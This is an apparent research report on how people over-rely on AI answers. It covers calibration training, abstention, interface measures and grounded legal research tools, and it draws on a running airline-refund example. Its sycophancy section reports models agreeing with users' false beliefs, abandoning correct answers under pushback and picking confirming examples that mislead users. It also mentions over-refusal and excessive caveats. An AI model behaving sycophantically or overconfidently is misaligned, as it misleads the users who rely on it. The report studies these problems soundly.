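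Abstaining is harder when a question assumes something false, as when a customer asks how to claim a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model handled false premises honestly in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On a difficult test of facts in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly and said it was unsure about 55.2%, which leaves about 33% answered correctly. Roughly three in four of the answers it gave were therefore correct, but users would have had no answer to more than half the questions.

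A model can also give a vaguer answer instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "sometime in autumn" when asked for a birthday. They define "behavioural calibration" as giving the most useful response that the model is at least t confident in. The airline's assistant could have said that some tickets are refundable and that the customer should look up her fare type before cancelling.

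### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Models often sound more confident than they should, partly because of preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't easily check the facts and tend to pick the more confident answer, the language model learns to sound confident.

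A 2024 study by Zhou and others, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that human raters often preferred confident-sounding responses whether or not they were correct, and that reward models tended to favour certainty over accuracy. Readers also took plain statements as confident ones, so a model can convey too much certainty without using words like "definitely".

Newer methods reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. Standard training for reasoning models gives 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason that the benchmarks do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead makes the model state a confidence q along with its answer and adds a scoring rule for q. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model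 is right 60% of the time on some kind of question:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.33 |

The penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

The Brier score also rewards a model for giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that gets half its questions right and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.25. If it assigned 80% to the right answers and 40% to the wrong ones, the penalty would fall to 0.10.

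If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for right answers removes this incentive. If the reward is that point minus the Brier penalty, a model that states its true chance p of being right receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a proof that, for a certain class of scoring rules, this kind of training rewards both accuracy and calibration.

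Other methods apply the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score to grade the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence levels, so the model does best by putting all the probability on the level closest to its actual chance of being correct. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a method from Stangel and colleagues that treats the stated confidence as a bet, so the model gains most when it is confident and right and loses most when it is confident and wrong.

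These proofs assume a fully optimised model. A real model may fall short, particularly on questions unlike those it was trained on. Researchers are still revising the methods. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and aims to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy. All of these methods need training questions with answers that software can mark right or wrong, as in mathematics or trivia. Calibration learned on such questions may not carry over to questions about fare rules.

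Readers also need to see how confident the model is. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that this helps, since people were better at judging answers when researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence.

### Sycophancy and selective evidence

Preference training can also teach a model to agree with people, because raters like agreement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite two studies that measured how common this is. Wang and colleagues found that models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it as an opinion. Fanous and colleagues found that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A provider that acts on user ratings may make this worse, since Rathje and colleagues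 found that people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again.

Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy can mislead people even when everything the model says is true. Suppose someone is trying to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. She has seen 2-4-6 and thinks "goes up by twos" and "all even numbers" are equally likely. She tells a chatbot her guess is "goes up by twos", and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. This fits both rules, but a random set of even numbers would rarely go up by twos. Say the example is ten times as likely under her rule. If she assumes the chatbot picked it without regard to her guess, she should favour her rule by 10 to 1, and after a second such example by 100 to 1. Her reasoning follows from that assumption, but the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess, so they are no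 evidence for it.

In one experiment, 557 people recruited online played three rounds of a rule-guessing game with GPT-5.1-Chat. The true rule was that all three numbers in a set must be even.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Instructed to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
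| Instructed to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the model behaved much as it did when instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants became more confident, and only about one in seventeen found the rule. Random examples made people far less confident, which was appropriate for the 70% who never found the rule.

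The difference between the default chatbot and random examples is large and unlikely to be chance, but the difference between the default and contradicting chatbots is only just significant. People who got random examples were the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), which may have distorted the −56.8 figure. The game took about five minutes and participants had nothing at stake, so the results may not carry over to beliefs people care about.

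A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. With about 100 people per group, the improvement over the default may not be real. But the result suggests that a provider won't solve this problem just by training a model to compliment users less, since the harm came from the choice of examples.

A hallucination test would also miss it, because every example was consistent with the true rule. In the refund case, the customer might say she thinks her ticket is refundable, and the assistant might correctly reply that flexible tickets are refundable. She could easily cancel because of that reply.

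### What providers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, states that it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. It also tells models not to be sycophantic. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, asks for calibrated uncertainty and warns against sycophancy. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it.

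These principles leave a lot unspecified. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the company's guidance a vague ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Penalties of 0.1 and 9 for errors both fit that ranking, but a model should answer when it is 10% confident under the first and should not answer when it is 89% confident under the second. Anthropic's test has a similar gap. The refund customer would surely endorse relying on the airline's assistant for the airline's own rules if it got them right.

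OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. This should reduce underreliance, but a caveat that is excessive in most conversations may still prompt some users to check the output.

The card also includes an "emotional reliance" test, on which Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test assesses whether the model keeps appropriate boundaries with users under 18 in difficult conversations, so it measures the model's replies and not how much anyone came to depend on them. The hallucination and abstention figures above also describe what models write and don't show how many people believed the wrong answers. To measure that, a provider could let people use a new model on questions it sometimes gets wrong, and publish how often they accept its wrong answers alongside its error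 rate.

### Information that developers need

A developer deciding whether to add a check needs to know how often the model will be wrong on the questions the application's users ask. System cards are poor guides to this. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in the Astra card from deliberately difficult conversations, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly question what a score of 85% on a general benchmark would mean to an everyday user. They want providers to publish plain summaries of expected performance and to tell people when a model changes, which would have helped anyone who switched to GPT-5.1.

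The airline will still have to test its assistant on refund questions, because the provider doesn't have the questions or the answers. But the provider could make the testing easier by reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately for each subject, instead of a single accuracy score.

A model provider could also supply a calibrated confidence score with each answer. The provider would be responsible for making sure the score is accurate, and the developer would decide how high it must be before a customer sees the answer. This division would be sensible because the right threshold varies a great deal between applications.

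### Stakes, system prompts and complacency

Suppose a right answer about a refund saves the customer a phone call worth $5, a wrong one costs her $50, and if the assistant doesn't answer, she makes the call. A wrong answer costs ten times what a right one saves, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, confident. For someone trying to remember the name of a film, a wrong answer might hurt only as much as a right one helps, which makes the threshold 50%. A model that applied 50% everywhere would give the customer refund answers with a 60% chance of being right, at an average loss of $17 each, while one that applied 91% everywhere would not name a film it was 85% sure of.

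The threshold also depends on how much users check the answers. If every customer spent $2 worth of time checking and caught 80% of errors, a right answer would gain the customer $3 and a wrong one would cost $12 on average, so the threshold would fall to 80%. The provider therefore can't decide how often the model should abstain without knowing how people rely on its answers, and providers usually don't have that information.

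Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users. Santosh Vempala, a member of the team, said in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the target could change with the context. The team's experiment suggests that developers can get part of the benefit now if their instructions state the penalty for errors.

Instructions can also have the opposite effect. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 that only right answers would earn credit and that it should always guess, its share of right answers rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it answered every question as instructed, its share of wrong answers rose from about 30% to 54%. The researchers put this instruction in the question itself, but a developer could put it in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every user's message. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers'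 instructions over users', and reports that Astra scored 99.99% on tests of whether it follows this order. A developer can therefore probably make an assistant that never hedges, even if the provider carefully trained the model to express doubt.

The provider has even less control over how users react to a better model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as models improve, their output becomes more convincing, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect. People may also check less when errors are rare, as the earlier arithmetic on checking showed.

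Users who check less as a model improves can undo only a limited amount of the improvement, because their acceptance rate for wrong answers can't rise above 100%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Even if people like these stopped checking altogether, they would accept fewer wrong answers in total if the error rate fell by more than about 20%. For a lawyer who accepts only 20% of wrong answers, the error rate would have to fall by more than 80% to guarantee the same result, because the lawyer's acceptance rate could rise much further.

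## What developers can change in the interface

Any model a developer uses will give some wrong answers. The developer decides what accompanies each answer, including warnings, signs of uncertainty, explanations, links, and steps users must take before continuing. These measures can make users more skeptical, make answers easier to check, or get users to think harder.

Three of the experiments below used answers that were wrong half the time. In these experiments, a measure raises accuracy only if it improves discrimination (following right answers and rejecting wrong ones), not if it just makes people follow fewer answers. Suppose people follow 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones to yes-or-no questions, so they get 65% of the questions right. If a warning lowers both follow rates by ten percentage points, they still get 65% right, because they lose as many right answers as they gain.

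### General disclaimers

The easiest measure to add is a fixed sentence under every answer that tells users to check it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a sentence and two other measures on 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from law school admission tests and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy.

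One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the user's full situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model was unsure of, and for a fourth, they removed the final answer and left only the reasoning. These are the results for the reasoning questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

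| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between the first two columns, which Bo and colleagues use to assess appropriate reliance. But this was the only significant improvement (p = 0.04) in twelve comparisons with the plain-advice group, across three measures and several ways of scoring the jar estimates, so it could easily be luck. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task.

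It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have helped. The same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it could not show people which advice to doubt. People who saw it spent little more time on the advice than the plain-advice group did, which suggests it did not make them read much more carefully.

A disclaimer costs almost nothing to add, though people rated the advice as less helpful when it had one. The effect may also wear off. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, whereas someone who sees the same line under every reply for a year will probably stop reading it. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the warning or showing it only where errors are common. (Companies may also add disclaimers for legal reasons, whatever their effect on users.)

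### Highlighting uncertain words

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Some providers give developers these probabilities, so an application can colour low-probability tokens. Bo and colleagues used strong red for tokens with a probability below about 37% and light pink for other tokens below about 61%.

On the reasoning questions, highlighting significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often. For the jars, the share of people who almost completely adopted helpful advice fell from 47% to 30%. Highlighting seems to have made people warier of advice in general. It was also the only one of the three measures that made people rate the advice as less accurate.

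Part of the problem may be that a token's probability reflects how many other ways the model could have continued the text, rather than how likely the statement is to be false. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which generated code contained a 1 where it needed −1. Highlighting by probability marked the function's name, because many names would have worked, but did not mark the error.

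Researchers compared two ways of highlighting tokens in generated code, one based on the model's probabilities and the other on which tokens programmers were most likely to change. To find the likely changes, they asked nine programmers to fix code written by OpenAI's Codex model and recorded their edits. Another 30 programmers then worked on three of the same tasks. These programmers finished faster and made better-targeted changes with highlights based on likely edits. Highlights based on the model's probabilities had no benefit over plain code on any of several measures.

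This experiment was close to the best case for highlighting, because the researchers already knew where people would edit this exact code. A real product would have to predict edits to code nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues think a company could learn to do this from large logs of programmers' edits, which the developer of a code editor may well have. Every piece of code in their experiment contained errors, so the results don't show whether highlights would make people waste time on correct code.

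The programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted to know why the system was uncertain and to control how much it highlighted.

Highlights may work better when people can look up more information. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023), people used a search tool built on a language model to choose between two cars, and they searched more when the tool signalled low confidence in certain measurements. Bo and colleagues' participants couldn't look up the number of jellybeans in a jar, so they could only respond by trusting the advice less.

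### Putting doubt into words

A developer can also have the assistant express doubt in its answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two ways of doing this in an experiment with 404 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw responses based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Half of these responses were wrong. Everyone could use any other resource.

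For one group, half the responses began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which responses expressed doubt, so those responses were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

People who saw AI responses that expressed no doubt got 63.9% of the questions right. Expressing doubt in the first person raised this to 72.8%, a statistically significant improvement. Expressing doubt impersonally raised it to 67.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who answered without AI did best, at 74.2%.

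The researchers also looked separately at right and wrong responses. The figures for people without AI show how often they happened to reach the same answer as the system:

| | Agreed when the system was right | Agreed when the system was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain responses only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, no doubt expressed | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, doubt expressed | 89.2% | 48.0% |
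| Impersonal group, no doubt expressed | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, doubt expressed | 83.1% | 52.0% |

This breakdown was exploratory, so the differences are only suggestive. Seeing first-person doubt in some answers seems to have made people more cautious about the others. Even when the response expressed no doubt, that group accepted fewer wrong answers than the plain-response group (56% against 67%). Reading "I'm not sure" now and then may have reminded them that the system could be wrong.

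Comparing answers within each group, however, shows a larger effect for impersonal doubt, which lowered agreement with wrong answers by 15 points and with right answers by 12. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the system. Developers therefore have reason to test Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person doubt is more effective before relying much on it.

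Since the doubt was random, it could improve accuracy only by making people more careful. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

Expressing doubt at random would be a poor policy for an assistant that is usually right. By the figures above, an impersonal expression of doubt lowers users' accuracy by 12 points when the answer is right and raises it by 15 when the answer is wrong, so it helps overall only if more than about 43% of the answers it accompanies are wrong. For first-person doubt, the threshold is about 26%. A developer therefore needs a model that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which depends mostly on how the provider trains it.

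First-person expressions of doubt also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain responses. Impersonal expressions of doubt did not lower willingness (3.36). A developer who wants returning customers might therefore choose impersonal wording, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

Stronger wording can have a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases:

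| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The rates are all multiples of 4%, so each one probably comes from about 25 judgements. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore mean nothing, though the difference between 4% and 96% is surely meaningful. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with more than 70% of the responses that expressed doubt. The full explanation and links that followed may have outweighed a few words of doubt at the start.

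### Explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, which gives little support to the idea that explanations help users spot mistakes. People often expect them to help because a wrong answer should come with a bad explanation. The researchers recruited 308 American adults, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions using responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the responses were wrong. Half included an explanation written by ChatGPT, and half included three links to sources. The researchers asked participants not to search the internet themselves.

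| Response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of accuracy on right and wrong responses. People did worse than chance with the bare answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water.)

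Explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. People accepted 82.8% of wrong answers with an explanation, compared with 78.2% without one. When answers also came with sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Explanations seemed to raise agreement somewhat more for right answers than for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two effects.

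The experiment may overstate the effect of explanations in ordinary use. Every participant saw some responses with explanations and some without, which could make those without seem suspicious. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no explanation. Customers whose assistant always provides explanations would not see this contrast.

Explanations also led people to rate responses as better justified and more useful, and made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, compared with 28% after an answer with one. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 65% and 28%, so wrong explanations reduced people's desire to ask more about as much as right ones did.

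### Contradictions

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did contain a visible warning, because they contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so Brazil's share would be about half.

People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference.

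Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could highlight contradictions. This seems more promising than highlighting improbable words, because two statements that can't both be true are good evidence of an error. However, it doesn't help with explanations that are consistent but wrong, which people accepted most often.

### Sources

When there was no explanation, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points. They also seemed to raise agreement with right answers by six points, though that increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was significant, so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

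All 308 participants saw four responses with links, but 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked accepted 63% of its answers, people who had links but didn't click accepted 76%, and people without links accepted about 81%. Since people chose whether to click, the first two groups may have differed in how careful they were. Even so, 63% is a high acceptance rate for people who had just opened a page on the subject.

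These sources, supplied by the AI search engine Perplexity, were unusually good. The researchers found them to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, its links tended to point to evidence against it. That won't always happen in a real product. A model that misreads an outdated fare rule may link to that rule, and a customer who clicks will find apparent confirmation. Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists gave up right answers far more often when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. An airline that wants its links to protect customers has to keep the linked pages up to date.

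Users take longer when an answer includes sources. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes per question with links and 0.89 minutes without them. They still seemed to like having the links. Links raised people's ratings of how well justified and useful Theta's answers were, and made them more confident in their own answers, including when Theta was wrong.

A developer could leave out the explanation and show only links. This gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, but only because Theta was wrong so often. Adding an explanation to the links raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, the explanation would raise overall accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than 57% of the time.

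Whether the explanation helps also depends on how much harm wrong answers do. In the earlier refund example, following a right answer saved the customer $5 and following a wrong one cost her $50. With those stakes, the explanation helps only if the assistant is wrong less than about 7% of the time.

In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. Asking for sources worked better. Across both rounds, seven of the 11 cases where someone overcame a wrong answer involved checking a source. So a button that asks the model to reconsider is probably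 less useful than one that opens the sources.

### Making a check cheaper

If few people open links, one remedy is to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether this reduces overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as in the inequality earlier in this report, and that explanations in previous experiments hadn't reduced the effort. Checking an explanation of a reading comprehension answer can take as long as answering the question, so people might as well accept the answer or do the task themselves.

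In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who got an explanation accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got only the suggestion. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and higher pay for right answers also reduced it. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easier to understand or when the task was harder.

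This fits the results for Theta. Its explanations made the answer more persuasive but not much easier to verify, because they were paragraphs of further claims that a reader who doubted the answer had no quick way to check either.

The maze was a favourable test because a person can see everything needed to judge the suggestion. A refund answer depends on facts outside the conversation, but the developer can bring some of them in. The assistant could show the sentence of the fare rules that applies, with the customer's ticket type marked in it, instead of linking to all forty pages. She could then compare it with her booking in a few seconds. If the software finds the right sentence, this sort of explanation would make the answer easier to check, which the maze experiments suggest is useful.

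### Conversational style and a button for checking

The developer's instructions to the model also set the assistant's tone. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got back false information, some of it absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. A more conversational style made people more likely to find the information credible, according to the Penn State University news release *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

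The study also varied whether people could check the answer. One group got neither a warning nor a way to check. A second saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The other two got a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for one group and compulsory for the other.

The icon alone made no difference, which is another reason to doubt that the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment had much effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the option clicked, whereas Google users clicked a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits. A prominent button may be more inviting than a list of links, but people who think they are testing a health assistant may also be more inclined to press buttons.

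People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the check may not explain all of their lower trust. Since every answer was false, anything that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. A plainer style might reduce belief in true health information just as much. The experiment also measured belief, not behaviour, and someone who half believes the claim about ginger may still go to an oncologist.

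### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing doesn't depend on the user deciding to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced the approach to research on AI advice. In the study, the interface made people do something before they could use the AI's help. In one version, they had to wait for it to appear. The AI was not a language model, and it helped with judgements about food, such as estimating calories from a photo.

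According to the summary in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze paper, forcing made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but also fewer of its right ones. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose a design by asking users which they preferred would tend to pick a less effective one.

Bo and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model by withholding its answer. For the reasoning questions, the model argued for an option without naming it. For the jars, it gave every step of the calculation except the last, which the user had to do.

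On the reasoning questions, this lowered the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 37%. They also followed somewhat less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. The results for the jars were worse. Counting any movement toward the advice, people followed 57% of the unhelpful advice, down from 85%, but only 67% of the helpful advice, down from 91%. Many apparently kept their own guess rather than do a little arithmetic. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, those who did engage with the advice took nearly twice as long as with plain advice.

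All four groups in that experiment had to answer alone before they saw any advice. Bo and colleagues point out that this is itself a kind of cognitive forcing, so the figures show only the additional effect of withholding the answer. Having a chatbot ask for the user's own answer first might help more, but most users would find this maddening, and many, like the refund customer, have no answer to give.

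Waiting and arithmetic add time or effort to using every answer, which may be why they reduce reliance on right and wrong answers alike. A step that addresses the likely source of error might work better. For example, the airline's assistant could ask the customer to pick her ticket type from her booking before it shows a refund rule. She would have to look at the fact that decides the answer, and the assistant would have it too. None of these experiments tested such a step.

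### Which measures help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Showing sources has the best evidence of helping users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Having the model express doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") also raised users' accuracy when half the answers were wrong, and the disclaimer may have helped on one task. Highlighting words by their probability, withholding the answer and cognitive forcing (making users think before they accept an answer) mostly lowered reliance overall, while explanations mostly raised it.

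In the two experiments with the clearest improvements, people could open links or search for themselves. When they had only the advice and their own reasoning, making them more doubtful mostly led them to reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. A developer who adds a warning should therefore put a quick way to check the advice beside the warning.

Lower reliance can still be worthwhile when the stakes are high. For example, a hospital whose assistant advises on drug doses might accept more underreliance in exchange for less overreliance.

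The table puts the measures with some evidence of better discrimination first. None of the entries come from long-term use.

| Measure | Overreliance | Underreliance | User satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links to accurate sources | Lower | Perhaps slightly lower | Higher ratings, but more time per question |
| First-person doubt | Lower | Little change | Less willing to use the system |
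| General disclaimer | Somewhat lower | No clear change | Rated less helpful |
| Highlights based on likely edits | Faster, better-targeted corrections | All the code had errors | Rated more useful than probability highlights |
| Explanations that are quick to check | Lower, especially on hard tasks | The experiments focused on overreliance | People valued them more |
| Impersonal doubt | Perhaps lower | Perhaps higher for the doubtful answers | No loss of willingness to use the system |
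| Highlights based on word probability | Lower on reasoning questions | Higher when counting near-complete adoption of estimates | Rated less helpful and less accurate |
| Withheld final answer | Lower | Higher on estimates | Rated less helpful, and slower to use |
| Cognitive forcing before AI help | Lower | Higher | Best-performing designs were the least liked |
| Explanations in ordinary prose | Higher | Lower | Higher ratings, fewer follow-up questions |
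| Button for checking the answer | Lower trust in false answers among those who clicked | All the answers were false | Nearly half used it when it was optional |
| Less conversational style | False answers less credible | All the answers were false | Assistant seems more like a machine |

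## What developers can check before and after an answer is shown

Links and warnings leave the user to catch errors. A developer can also catch some errors before the user sees them and find others afterwards. Suppose the refund customer types, "If I cancel today, can I get my money back?"

### Deciding which questions to answer

The application can send a question to staff instead of answering it. In an earlier example, the assistant got 1% of refund questions about routine tickets wrong and 30% of those about unusual tickets, which made up one question in ten. In every 1,000 questions, that means 9 wrong answers about routine tickets and 30 about unusual ones. If the application sends every question about an unusual ticket to staff, the 9 wrong answers about routine tickets remain. If it recognises only 80 of the 100 questions about unusual tickets and sends those to staff, 15 of the original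 39 remain.

Customers rarely know that their ticket is unusual, so the application should get the ticket type from the booking instead of guessing it from the question. This limit means staff have to handle up to 100 more questions, and about 70 of those customers would otherwise have received a correct answer immediately.

### Grounding the answer in documents

If the application accepts the question, it can search the airline's documents and base the answer on the passages it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

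Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and found the error rates of 17% to 33% that UNC Law Library cites. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them in advance, put them to three commercial tools between March and May 2024, and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

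| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated more often than these tools, so grounding probably helped. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, so it often couldn't give a complete answer. This makes it look safer in the table than it was. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Limiting the documents a tool can search doesn't make it reliable on the questions it still answers.

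These rates don't describe ordinary legal work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. One false statement was also enough to fail a long answer, which counted against Westlaw because its answers were the longest. The products have changed since then. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason.

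*VLAIR* (2025), a later test by Vals AI, found better results for different products. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 research questions, collected in July 2025. Three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four scored higher than lawyers working without generative AI. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid sources.

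An accuracy of 80% doesn't imply a 20% hallucination rate, because Vals AI used a different scoring method and graders could give partial credit. ChatGPT searched the web, so its score doesn't show that grounding is useless. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing, so the test can't show whether Lexis and Westlaw have improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that such studies appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each cover particular tools at one point in time.

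Lawyers were still getting into trouble with grounded tools in 2026. In April, a federal appeals court removed a court-appointed lawyer from a case and denied him payment for the appeal. He had let staff draft briefs with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, and filed them without properly checking the citations, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* reports that the main brief misquoted a real case and misrepresented what it decided.

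### How a real source can accompany a false answer

Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved, and sorted the likely causes of error into categories. An error could have more than one cause. The last column applies their categories to the airline.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | A similar error about refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
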